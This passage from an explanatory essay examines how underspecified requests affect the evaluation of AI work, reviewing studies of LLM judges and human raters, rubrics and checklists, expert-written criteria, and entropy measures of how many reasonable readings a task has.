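The 11 datasets recorded only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to reconstruct people's response sets. They did this using β, the probability that someone who chose the negative option, such as "not fluent", would also have considered the positive one reasonable. At β = 0.3, three in ten of the people who chose "not fluent" would have included "fluent" as well. They assumed that anyone who chose the positive option had ruled out the negative one.

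They could measure β for the models, which had answered both kinds of prompt, and it varied a lot, from 0.1 to 0.53 on the fluency task. This is the most solid finding because it rests on ratings the models actually gave. It shows that two LLM judges can treat the same borderline summary differently just because the form demands one answer. For people, they tried a range of values based on the models' results, so the size of the gap depends on how human judges would have filled in a form they were never given.

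The comparison also favours response sets by design. Decision consistency and estimation bias both treat people's reconstructed response sets as the correct answer. The recommended way of choosing an LLM judge compares its response sets with those same sets, while the standard methods use only forced choices, so the recommended method is likely to do better. The experiments show how much a developer can lose by using forced choices when response sets are what matters, but a developer who only needs to predict which single option most people will pick has less reason to worry.

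Developers who already have forced-choice ratings can collect both forced-choice and response-set ratings for only 100 to 200 items, use them to estimate how people's single choices relate to their response sets, and apply the estimate to the rest. In the experiments, this worked almost as well as collecting response sets for every item. The estimate assumes that this relation is the same for every item in a task, which is more plausible for short comments than for reports with different purposes.

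Most of the items are short. In three tasks, people judge whether a sentence or brief story fits with another, and in one they rate how toxic an online comment is. Two tasks involve chatbot replies. The other five involve news articles. In four of these, people rate summaries, and in the fifth they check a single sentence against the article. No task involves judging a long research report or software that an agent spent hours building. Judges of longer work have more to overlook and more purposes to guess at, so errors and differences in interpretation could both be more common, but the experiments don't measure either for such work.

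Judge error gets less attention than the rating form. Guerdan and colleagues studied it only in simulations, with 50 artificial LLM judges. In those simulations, errors mattered less than differences in how people and models broke ties, and they had little effect on prevalence estimates unless they favoured one option. Errors in the interview example do favour one option, because every one turns a Yes into a No. The simulations also gave errors only to the people, which helps to explain why errors changed the ranking of the LLM judges so little.

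That last assumption looks optimistic. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that LLM judges gave inconsistent scores when they rated the same material in separate runs, and that in the worst case the scores were almost arbitrary. This inconsistency is easier to test for in a model than in a person, because a model can rate the same report again without remembering its first answer. As with people, the variation has two possible causes. The model may choose at random between two ratings it would select as reasonable, or the ratings it would select as reasonable may change from run to run. Running the response-set prompt several times would help distinguish these causes, because only the second would change the set.

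### What a firm split leaves open

Suppose the manager had complete data of this kind for the interview report. Her colleagues tick the same boxes twice and stand by their answers after rereading the report. Sixty per cent accept only Yes and 40 per cent accept only No. She can rule out guessing and most slips, but she still doesn't know whether the request was ambiguous.

As with the judges who took "helpful" in two senses, consistent answers can't show whether the 40 per cent had a different meeting in mind or have higher standards. The model counts both as genuine differences because it doesn't include the judges' reasons. Telling these judges that the report is for the research team should change their answers only if they had the wrong meeting in mind.

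## Do judges agree more when they are told what the user wanted?

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) gave judges an invented description of what the user wanted and measured how often they agreed on which of two chatbot responses was better. By their summary, agreement rose by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points among LLM judges and 3 to 5 among people. But the judges who received the description were also told to check each response against it point by point, so the checking may have caused the rise, rather than knowing what the user wanted.

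### How many queries leave something out

Malaviya and colleagues sampled 3,580 queries from five benchmarks. Most of the queries came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. The researchers had GPT-4o label each query by type, with more than one label allowed.

| Type | Example | % of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs? | 76 |
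| Closed-ended | What is the capital of France? | 27 |
| Subjective | Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century? | 19 |
| Incomplete | What is the best team in the league? | 18 |
| Ambiguous | What is a transformer? | 2 |

The 76 per cent is the share of open-ended queries, which are not necessarily underspecified. An open-ended query can have many good answers and still include everything needed to decide whether an answer is right. Incomplete and ambiguous queries together make up at most 20 per cent. The figure for ambiguity is low partly because the question about the best team counts as incomplete, although it means something different for each league. The labels are also rough. No query should be both open-ended and closed-ended, but the two shares add up to 104 per cent, so GPT-4o must have given some queries both labels.

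Malaviya and colleagues used a looser test to choose the queries for their experiment. They asked three models whether it would help to know more about the user or the request, and all three answered yes for 1,881 queries (53 per cent).

### Inventing what the user wanted

For each of these queries, a language model wrote up to ten follow-up questions, each with a set of possible answers. When a user asked for a five-day holiday itinerary in Switzerland, the questions covered the budget (economy, mid-range or luxury), preferred activities and travelling companions. GPT-4o then picked one answer to each question, keeping the answers consistent with one another. The resulting list, which Malaviya and colleagues call the context, stood in for the user's intent.

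They had 251 people check the lists for 154 queries. By majority vote, about 76 per cent of the questions were important and about 90 per cent of the answer sets were realistic. The average list had nine questions, so a typical one probably included about two that people thought unimportant. Nobody asked the users who had written the queries, so the experiment can show whether judges agreed with one another, but not whether they came closer to what those users wanted.

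There were three settings. In the standard one, neither the models nor the judges saw the context. In the second, only the judges saw it. In the third, both the models and the judges saw it.

Malaviya and colleagues compared three pairs of 2024 models. For each pair and setting, three people judged the responses to each of 100 queries, for a total of 2,700 human ratings. Five LLM judges also rated each pair. All judges could pick either response or declare a tie.

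### What changed when judges saw the context

Agreement here is the average share of judges who gave the most common verdict. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the setting without context.

| Models compared | Judges | No context, % | Context for judges only, % | Context for models and judges, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 70.7 | 75.0 | 76.0 |
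| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | LLM judges | 68.0 | 78.3* | 74.5* |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | People | 66.0 | 71.3 | 74.7* |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | LLM judges | 64.0 | 74.6* | 74.9* |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 71.3 | 74.0 | 74.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | LLM judges | 73.2 | 81.0* | 75.9* |

In a later summary for the Allen Institute for AI, also titled *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2025) wrote that context "significantly improves agreement among both human and AI evaluators". All six increases were significant for LLM judges, but only one was significant for people, in the setting where the models had written new responses. The middle column is the cleanest test of telling judges the intent, because the judges compared the same kind of responses as before. People's agreement rose by 2.7 to 5.3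 points in that column, but none of the three increases was significant by itself.

These percentages also make agreement look higher than it was. With only two options, at least two of three people must agree, so three people tossing coins would score 75 per cent on average. If they picked at random among three options, including a tie, they would average 63 per cent. The human scores of 66 to 76 per cent are close to these chance scores.

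The published figures also imply that, without context, all three judges agreed on about 77 of the 300 comparisons and gave three different verdicts on 53. With context, they all agreed on 93 and gave three different verdicts on 32. Even after learning what the user supposedly wanted, at least one judge disagreed with the others in 69 per cent of comparisons. The remaining disagreement could be due to mistakes, different standards or details that the context left open.

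The model rankings also changed, but for human judges only when the models were given the context too. People preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49 per cent to 40 without any context, and by 51 to 41 when only the judges had the context. When the models had it as well, GPT-4o won by 53 to 33. The Gemma and Jamba pair followed the same pattern, while Claude stayed ahead of Llama throughout. For human judges, the reversals probably reflect how well each model adapted its response. LLM judges switched from Gemini to GPT-4o when only the judges had the context.

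Judges also explained their choices, and Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the explanations. The share based on surface features such as style, tone and length fell by 5 to 7 points when judges had context. Some of this drop may result from how the explanations were sorted, because following the context counted as content, and only judges who had context could mention it.

When no one states the intent, the model has to assume a user. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how well GPT-4o's default responses suited various users. Ratings were higher for Western, better-off, and young or middle-aged users, and for people with a basic understanding of the topic. Human ratings matched Gemini's moderately well for age and culture (correlations of 0.65 and 0.53) but poorly for income (0.28). If judges assume the same user as the model, they may agree that a response is good even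 though it doesn't suit the person who asked.

### A list to check as well as an intent

People in the two settings with context had to mark whether each response satisfied each answer to the follow-up questions before giving an overall preference. With nine questions and two responses, that's about 18 checks. People without context chose a response and explained why. The people with context therefore knew more about the user, but they had also read the responses more closely and had a checklist for comparing them.

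The instructions for LLM judges went further. Without context, the judges were told to choose the better response, but with context they were told to check each answer and choose the response that met more of the constraints and was the most relevant and complete. Two judges who check the same constraints will often agree, whether or not those constraints matter to the user. Malaviya and colleagues themselves suggest that LLM judges gained more than people because they systematically check explicit constraints.

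Another of their results fits this explanation. Agreement was highest, at 77 to 83 per cent, in comparisons where one response satisfied more of the listed answers than the other, so that counting them would pick a winner. It isn't clear whether these ratings came from humans or LLM judges. The table labels them as human, but its baseline figures are identical to those for LLM judges.

### Four groups of judges

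A cleaner experiment would vary what judges know about the intent separately from how well they can check the work. Suppose the twelve-page report on the 40 interviews is for the research team, and a careful judge who knew this would accept it. The product manager randomly divides her colleagues into four groups. She tells two groups that the report is for the research team and shows the other two only the original request. Within each pair, one group gets ten minutes and no help, while the other gets an afternoon, the transcripts and training in interview analysis.

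The table gives the share of each group that would reject the report under four explanations. All the numbers are invented.

| Why colleagues reject the report | Intent hidden, quick check, % | Intent hidden, full check, % | Intent revealed, quick check, % | Intent revealed, full check, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They read the request differently | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| They miss things in the report | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
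| Both | 40 | 25 | 20 | 0 |
| They have different standards | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Most ordinary evaluations resemble the first column, where the four explanations look the same. In the first row, 40 per cent of colleagues assume the report is for the directors, and they stop rejecting it once they learn otherwise. In the second row, everyone assumes the right meeting, but people in a hurry overlook sections that are there. In the third, a quarter assume the wrong meeting, and a fifth of the rest miss something when they check quickly, so 25 + 0.2 × 75 = 40 per cent reject the report. In the last row, colleagues disagree over standards, and neither more information nor more time changes anyone's verdict. Repeated ratings can't distinguish this disagreement from one over the meeting.

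All four groups are needed because expertise can also help people guess the intent. Experienced analysts might know that the research team always meets on Thursdays. If 10 per cent of them rejected the report when the intent was hidden, compared with 40 per cent of the colleagues in a hurry, the manager might conclude that the hurried colleagues had been careless. The third group would show her that this was wrong, because colleagues with ten minutes would stop rejecting the report once they knew which meeting it was for.

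The experiment also needs about 150 judges in each group to distinguish 40 per cent from 25 per cent reliably, although a researcher could spread the judges over many reports.

The result would still be misleading if the manager revealed the intent through a checklist. Suppose all the rejections come from slips, and going through any checklist section by section cuts rejections from 40 to 10 per cent. Colleagues given a checklist of the research team's needs would reject the report less often, and the manager would wrongly attribute the drop to the information about the meeting.

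To rule this out, she could give another group an equally long list that reveals nothing about the purpose, with items such as whether the report states the number of interviews and whether every section has a heading. If rejections also fall to 10 per cent in that group, the checking explains the whole improvement. If they stay at 40 per cent with the irrelevant list and fall to zero with the relevant one, the intent explains it. The irrelevant list would also show how much agreement rises just because everyone counts the same things. She could tell a further group the intent in one plain sentence, without a list.

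### Recent studies that supply part of the design

Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, tested how much agreement comes from shared criteria alone. Three LLM judges (Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) scored writing tasks. When each judge wrote its own criteria, their scores correlated at only about 0.24. The researchers then gave all three judges the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) but still let each write its own criteria under them. By their calculation, this restored 62 per cent of the total agreement. The headings don't describe what any particular user wanted, so this is good evidence that a shared structure can make LLM judges agree without a shared understanding of the user's intent.

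Song and colleagues also show why agreement is a poor final measure. One task asked for a pitch to investors in a Chinese education company after 2021. The response promised rapid growth from tutoring schoolchildren, which China had banned companies from doing for profit in 2021. Gemini scored it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude 9.3. When the judges were made to recall relevant knowledge first, Claude's score fell to 6.5 while Gemini's stayed at 9.9. The two agreed less, even though Claude had now noticed the legal problem. In the interview example, the verdicts of careful judges who know the intent would be a better standard than agreement within each group.

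Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, came closer to testing an irrelevant checklist. Five LLM judges from three companies scored news summaries using a rubric, a list of separate criteria. One of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, also rewrote the criteria on which the judges disagreed most. As a control, it rewrote the same number of other criteria, chosen at random. Agreement among the judges (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.58 with the original rubric, 0.65 after the targeted rewrites and 0.57 in the control.

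Rewriting arbitrary criteria did not raise agreement, and breaking the original rubric into a list lowered alpha slightly, to 0.56. These results are some evidence against the simplest version of the checklist explanation. But the judges had a rubric in every condition, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when judges go from no criteria to some, as they did in *Contextualized Evaluations*.

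The targeted changes also did not bring the judges detectably closer to human experts. Han and Kim suggest that the rewriting may have given an unclear criterion a meaning the experts didn't share. On two other datasets of medical conversations and casual dialogue, agreement among the judges did not rise by the minimum Han and Kim had set in advance.

Other work on rubrics gives mixed results. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that adding examples and context to a rubric increased agreement between LLM judges and people, while more complex criteria tended to reduce it. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) found that using checklists for selected questions tended to help LLM judges choose between two responses, but helped less consistently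 when they scored one response at a time.

An LLM judge may also ignore what the criteria say. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test in which researchers reversed the meaning of a medical criterion and left the response unchanged. The judge reversed its verdict in only 17 per cent of cases for one model's responses and 32 per cent for another's. The interview experiment could include a similar test by telling another group of judges that the report is for the directors. Judges who use the intent should then reject it.

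The closest study to a test of hiding and revealing intent with human judges comes from research on search engines. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had eight researchers rate how relevant short texts were to 43 queries, with two researchers per query. The researchers weren't told what the searcher had wanted, so they wrote their own descriptions of it. For a query about speech disorders caused by cerebral palsy, one imagined the sibling of someone with the condition, and the other imagined a medical reader who already knew the terms. Their agreement on that query was barely above chance.

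Parry and colleagues then had the researchers rate texts for three queries using fixed descriptions of the intent. Half the group followed one description and half followed another. They report how agreement differed between queries, not how it changed for the same query once people had a description. With only three queries, the result is weak evidence about the effect of revealing intent.

Two studies cover the judge's expertise. The physicians studied by Borgohain and Mariathas were all experts, but nobody gave them the information missing from the prompts. *Why They Link* (2026) labelled people's reasons for including links in social media posts. It compared paid workers with experts, who were the researchers themselves, and separately tested whether workers agreed more after seeing the surrounding conversation. It did not give both groups the same posts with and without that context.

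Judges can disagree even when they have the same intent in mind, as a second query in the search study shows. The user asked whether Charles de Gaulle airport is in the main part of Paris. Both researchers independently decided that the user wanted the distance or travel time to the city, and they described a perfect answer similarly. But one gave partial credit for any details about the journey, such as its cost, while the other required some mention of where the airport is in relation to Paris. Their agreement was almost as low as for the medical query.

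## What do experts fill in when an instruction is incomplete?

People who do a job regularly can use convention to fill in much of what a request leaves out. Suppose the product manager sends her 40 transcripts to an experienced analyst at her company instead of to an AI system. The analyst can work out several things the request doesn't mention. She knows who usually comes on Thursdays, so she can guess the audience, and she copies the format of the last summary her colleagues liked. She also knows what proof they expect, so she writes that 14 of the 40 complained about the pricing and adds a quotation, where a beginner might write only that customers dislike it. She keeps to the 40 interviews and doesn't bring in last year's survey. She leaves the original transcripts unedited and the customers' names out of the summary.

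*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes that linguists treat underspecification as a common feature of human language. In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice argued that speakers can leave so much out because people in a conversation expect each other to cooperate, which includes saying as much as the purpose of the exchange requires and no more. In his example, a driver says he is out of petrol and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The driver can infer that the garage is probably open and sells petrol, because otherwise the reply would be no help. A listener can make this kind of inference only if they know the purpose of the exchange.

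Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." People recognise a familiar face in a crowd without being able to explain how, and an analyst may recognise a weak summary in the same way. If a manager left something out because it seemed obvious, asking her can recover it, but asking may not recover what she can't put into words.

### How dietitians read three requests

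In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues asked five registered dietitians, five people who had previously consulted a nutrition professional, and five language models to write criteria for judging answers to the same three requests. The table gives one shortened criterion from each group.

| Request | A dietitian's criterion | A client's criterion | A language model's criterion |
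|---|---|---|---|
| Is this cinnamon cereal a good choice for managing my blood sugar? | Recommend cereals with under 20% of the Daily Value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and for protein | List every ingredient and all the nutrition facts | Assess the added sugar in detail |
| Which foods should I eat and avoid with Crohn's disease? | Give a daily fluid goal: half the person's weight in pounds, in ounces | Explain what Crohn's disease is | Give clear dietary advice tailored to a 25-year-old woman with Crohn's |
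| Which diets should I consider to lose weight? | Don't include specific diets such as ketogenic or intermittent fasting | Give examples of high-protein, low-sugar foods | Advise against harmful or unsustainable diets |

In the first request, the user wants to cut down on added sugar but doesn't say how much is too much. The dietitian sets a limit based on the Daily Value, a reference amount on American food labels. She also sets a minimum for protein, which the user didn't mention. The language model's criterion mostly restates the request.

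The dietitians also knew which questions to ask. Before seeing any answers, they wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about follow-up questions, while the clients and the language models wrote none. For example, the dietitians wanted the answer to include questions about the person's dietary history and preferences.

Everyone then read three AI-written answers to each request and could revise their criteria. The dietitians had written nothing about layout or readability beforehand, but after reading the answers they averaged 1.4 criteria on visual formatting and 4.2 on whether the answer was understandable. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet only after an answer recommended it. So a list that experts write in advance is also incomplete, either because some expectations are hard to state or because they form only when experts see the work. The averages are rough because each group had only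 five members and the researchers wrote the requests themselves.

### GDPval and its shortened requests

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study for OpenAI, tested models on tasks that professionals had based on their own work. The professionals, who came from 44 occupations and had an average of 14 years' experience, wrote 1,320 tasks. Each task had a request, often reference files, and a finished piece of work by a professional. For 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared models' work with the professional's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

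Experts who graded the same work agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time, where a tie paired with a win or a loss counted as half an agreement. Graders who picked winners at random would have agreed 50 per cent of the time. Other experts then reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost to the professional's, and they preferred GPT-5's version in about 23 per cent of their ratings.

The experts disagreed this much even though the requests were unusually complete. A reviewer from the same occupation confirmed that a colleague could do each task with the context provided, and graders rated 89 per cent of the tasks as well specified. Patwardhan and colleagues also excluded tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge or communication between people. Experts would probably agree less on ordinary requests, which leave more to guess. The prompts may still omit some shared conventions, because a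 reviewer from the same occupation could fill them in without noticing.

GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave it general instructions to check its layouts, keep charts legible and avoid excess words, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. A professional would usually follow these conventions of office work without a reminder.

In an experiment described in an appendix, the researchers cut the prompts to an average of 42 per cent of their original length. The shorter prompts left out details such as where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem, and what format to use. Experts graded GPT-5's work on them, and the model did worse than with the full prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. The experiment used an earlier version of the 220 tasks, so its win rates aren't comparable with the main results.

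The experiment doesn't show which omissions hurt GPT-5's performance. GPT-5 could have found the data by searching the files, and an experienced professional might know how to approach the problem without being told. But if convention allows several formats, only the person asking knows which one they want. Patwardhan and colleagues don't report how professionals would have done with the shorter prompts, or whether the graders saw the full ones. A grader with the full prompt could mark GPT-5 down for not using a format it couldn't have known was required.

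### Writing down what the request leaves out

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with 101 requests for research reports and 2,593 criteria for judging the reports. Many of the criteria are implicit requirements, which are points a well-informed person would expect even if the request doesn't ask for them. An explanation of a medical treatment, for example, should also mention side effects or costs. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5, and those weighted 4 or 5, whether positive or negative, are mandatory.

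They also rated how much each request leaves open. By their count, 72 of the 101 leave at least one important factor unspecified, and 17 leave three or more. Those 17 were the longest, averaging 130 words compared with 76 for the fully specified requests. Prompt length is therefore a poor guide to how much is missing, which is another reason to be careful with the 42 per cent figure in GDPval.

The best of three commercial research systems earned 68 per cent of the available points. Implicit requirements and criteria for combining information from several sources together accounted for 45 to 50 per cent of failures. The benchmark contains many implicit criteria, so this doesn't mean that systems failed them at a higher rate than other criteria. Most of the implicit criteria they missed were optional, so the systems usually covered what the rubric writers considered essential.

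The rubric writers had strong backgrounds in science or technology and worked on topics they knew, but they weren't necessarily specialists. One person wrote each request and its criteria, a second revised them with the first, and a third made final changes. The criteria therefore record what three well-informed people expected. The writers based the requests on online forums and brainstorming, so usually no user could confirm that the criteria matched what he or she wanted.

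When a language model rewrote the grading criteria with extra qualifiers and examples, the best LLM judge's agreement with human graders on Gemini's reports fell from 0.76 to 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement. Adding short examples alone had raised agreement from 0.73 to 0.76.

HealthBench applies the same approach to medicine, where missing information can make an answer unsafe. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop the benchmark's 5,000 conversations and their rubrics, and that even leading models were unreliable at seeking context. A checklist in *Enhancing the Medical Context-Awareness Ability of LLMs via Multifaceted Self-Refinement Learning* (2025) includes details that a health question may leave out, such as past illnesses, pregnancy, and whether the person can get to a clinic.

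Physicians often disagree about whether an answer has handled missing information well. Borgohain and Mariathas divided HealthBench's criteria into seven groups and found the most disagreement in the group on seeking context (30.0 per cent of cases) and the least in the group on how an answer expresses uncertainty (19.2 per cent). One possible reason is that physicians differ over which missing facts matter. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) would settle this in advance by listing, for each case, the essential questions separately from the merely useful ones. A model couldn't make up for omitting an essential question by asking several useful ones.

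Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models meet unstated requirements. They drew up 60 requirements, 20 each for explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. Each was considered important by at least one of three people. The researchers then wrote prompts that stated ten of a task's 20 requirements and checked the models' output against all 20.

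In 41.1 per cent of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. The figure was 70.7 per cent for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9 per cent for those that apply only in some situations. For example, a travel adviser should mention visas only if the trip crosses a border. Experts are useful partly because they know when such conditions apply. The success with format is compatible with GPT-5's formatting errors in GDPval, because Yang and colleagues tested conventions for text, while many GDPval tasks required slides, PDFs or spreadsheets.

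A model that meets a requirement without being told to may stop doing so after an update. Across updates of GPT-4o and Llama, compliance fell by more than 20 per cent for 5.9 per cent of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. But models meet a smaller share of requirements when the prompt states many of them. They met 98.7 per cent when the prompt contained one requirement, but with 19 in the prompt GPT-4o met 85.0 per cent and Llama 3.3 met 79.7 per cent. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better on both counts.

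### Why experts fill in different things

Two experts in the same field can fill the same gap in opposite ways. Szymanski and colleagues repeated their exercise with maths teachers, and one request was for help with the quadratic formula. Part of that formula, the discriminant, shows how many real solutions there are. After reading the AI-written answers, one high-school teacher decided that an answer shouldn't describe what the discriminant does, while another wanted it to cover the discriminant's implications. The first may have wanted to keep things simple for a beginner, and the second may have wanted to help the student see when the formula gives no real solution.

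Conventions also vary between countries, firms and specialities. The dietitian's limit on added sugar works in the United States, where food labels list added sugar separately. British labels give only total sugar, so a dietitian there would need a different rule. One consultancy may put its recommendation on the first page of a report, while another builds up to it, so an analyst who moves between them will put it in the wrong place at first. An emergency physician may want an answer about a severe headache to deal with a possible bleed in the brain first, while a family doctor may expect it to ask about sleep and stress.

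There is little evidence on how much such differences matter. HealthBench's developers, whom Borgohain and Mariathas quote, list speciality, tolerance for risk and communication style among the likely causes of disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that rating within one's own speciality made a difference, but they had to infer each physician's speciality from the cases that physician had rated, so they could easily have missed an effect. They also found that the physician's identity explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation in whether answers passed. Few physicians were consistently stricter than the rest, and most of the disagreement depended on the case. They didn't compare countries or employers.

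### Is the expert's reading the right one?

In the third nutrition request, a 35-year-old man asks which diets he should consider to lose weight. One dietitian would mark down an answer that includes the ketogenic diet or intermittent fasting. One client wanted more explanation of which diets help with weight loss and which help with building muscle. An answer that leaves out the popular diets could satisfy the dietitian but disappoint a man who wanted to compare them.

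The dietitian can argue that her criterion is closer to what he really wants. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) points out that patients leave out details partly because they don't know which ones matter. People also consult professionals to learn what they wouldn't have thought to ask. The man wants to lose weight but may not know that a strict diet can be hard to keep up. If he would agree with her after hearing her reasons, her reading serves his intent better than his own wording does.

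But she is guessing from the clients she usually sees. This man may have already discussed the ketogenic diet with his doctor and want only the facts. Another dietitian didn't want the answer about cereal to use the term "glycemic index", a measure of how quickly a food raises blood sugar. Most people may find the answer clearer without it, but someone managing their blood sugar may know the term and look for it. Conventions can also protect the professional, since advice to see a doctor reduces the risk of a complaint whether or not it helps the person asking.

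GDPval can't settle this, because members of the same profession wrote the requests, did the work and graded it, so the requester and the profession mostly read each request the same way. A better test would use people with real requests. Researchers could show the man one answer that follows the dietitian's criteria and another that compares the diets he asked about, and let him choose. They could then explain the dietitian's reasons and let him choose again. If he still preferred the comparison, her criteria weren't part of his intent.

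How far to trust the expert's reading depends on what is missing. Whether a food is likely to cause a flare-up of Crohn's disease is a question of fact that doesn't depend on the user's wishes. The product manager also can't waive a promise not to name her customers. But she does decide the purpose of the work, its audience and how to trade length against detail, so an expert's reading of these is only a sensible default until she says otherwise.

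The diet question involves both, since the dietitian knows more about the risks but the man can decide which diets to read about. An answer could compare the diets and explain the risks separately. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a prompt that tells a medical model to state its assumptions, ask focused questions when necessary, and flag important problems separately from the requested output. According to the developers, all four models they tried scored higher on HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark, with this prompt than without it. Because the prompt combines several instructions, the result doesn't show which of them helped.

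## How can the number of reasonable readings of a task be measured?

The product manager's request has three readings because the example includes three possible meetings. With a real request, someone has to find the readings before counting them. People can list them, or a model can attempt the task many times and a researcher can group the results. A third approach is to look for unanswered questions whose answers would change the result.

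### Asking people to list the readings

For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) paid workers to research 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. The workers searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer and reworded the question to fit each one. For example, the first Harry Potter film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in cinemas on 16 November, so the question of when it came out has more than one answer. More than half of the questions in the development and test sets had at least two answers.

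Workers who researched the same question often produced different lists of readings. Min and colleagues compared the lists using F1, which is 100 when two lists match and 0 when they share nothing, and the score was only 60.8. Another worker then reviewed and combined the lists. When the researchers checked 50 of these reviews, their own answers matched the workers' with an F1 of 89.0. This suggests that people mostly agree on whether a reading is valid once they have seen it, but miss some readings when they work alone.

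*ASQA* (2022) reports up to 46 readings for a single question from this collection. But a list of readings doesn't show how likely each one is. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) gives the example "She's from Boston", which could refer to Boston, Georgia, but typically doesn't. An assistant that asked which Boston the user meant would usually waste their time.

### Sampling attempts and grouping them

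A model's repeated attempts at a task give a rough weight to each reading, based on how often the model follows it. Suppose the AI system summarises the 40 interviews 20 times, starting afresh each time, and a colleague sorts the results by type of document.

| Type of summary | Attempts | Share (p) | −p log₂ p |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-page memo | 10 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| Thematic report | 6 | 0.3 | 0.521 |
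| Lines for slides | 4 | 0.2 | 0.464 |
| Total | 20 | 1.0 | 1.485 |

The total is the entropy, H, which measures how hard it is to predict the type of the next attempt:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The entropy H is about 1.49 bits here, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The effective number of readings is 2 to the power H, or about 2.8. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) explains this kind of number as the count of equally common types that would be as diverse as the actual mix, so three equally common types of summary would give exactly 3.

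If the attempts had split 18, 1 and 1, the effective number would be only 1.5, although all three documents would still be reasonable. The effective number reflects how often one model chooses each reading, so a reading the model rarely chooses adds little, even if many users would have meant it.

Zhang and Choi's method, IntentSim, samples possible intents instead of finished work. The model writes one clarifying question about the request, then plays the user and answers it ten times. A second model puts two answers in the same group if either implies the other, and the request's score is the entropy across the groups. One request was to translate "There, on the trunk." Sixty per cent of the simulated users meant "trunk" as the back of a car and 40 per cent meant a storage chest, which gives 0.97 bits, or almost two effective readings. When the request was to say how many Grammy Awards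 Whitney Houston has, 80 per cent meant awards she had won and 20 per cent meant nominations, which gives about 1.6 effective readings.

Sampling intents helps separate ambiguity from ignorance. A model that doesn't know how many awards a singer won may give several numbers even if the question is clear. Similarly, if five of the ten memos recommended dropping the feature and five recommended keeping it, the split would be about the evidence, not about what the manager wanted.

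IntentSim's measured benefit was modest. Zhang and Choi let the system ask for clarification on 10 per cent of requests. Choosing those requests at random would capture 10 per cent of the possible improvement. In six combinations of model and task, IntentSim captured 6 to 24 per cent, with an average of 14. The models were older ones (GPT-3 and Llama 2), and with only ten samples, many requests received identical scores.

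The method also depends heavily on the one question the model asks. If the model asks the manager how long the summary should be, the score won't reflect any uncertainty about who will read it. The grouping rule can hide differences too. "A memo for the directors" and "a report for the research team" both imply "a summary for the meeting", so if one simulated user gives that vague answer, all three answers end up in one group.

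For code, researchers can run the programs from different attempts on the same inputs and group those with identical outputs, as Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025) do in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*. One request was to "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels". In 90 per cent of attempts, DeepSeek-V3 wrote a program that swapped the case of consonants only. The other 10 per cent swapped the case of every letter and then replaced the vowels, which was the intended behaviour according to an example in the request. The effective number of readings is about 1.4.

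Researchers can do the same for agents by comparing how repeated runs end. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) do this in *LHAW* to classify tasks with missing information. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) tested whether unclear instructions contributed to differences between runs. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to state the success criteria explicitly, agents solved more tasks reliably, so some of the unreliability came from the instructions.

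### How finely to divide the groups

The number of readings depends on how finely someone divides the attempts into groups, so the same 20 summaries can yield almost any count from 1 to 20.

| Rule for grouping | Group sizes | Entropy, bits | Effective readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any summary of the interviews | 20 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Type of document | 10, 6, 4 | 1.49 | 2.8 |
| Type, with memos split by whether they quote customers | 5, 5, 6, 4 | 1.99 | 4.0 |
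| Exact wording | 20 groups of 1 | 4.32 | 20.0 |

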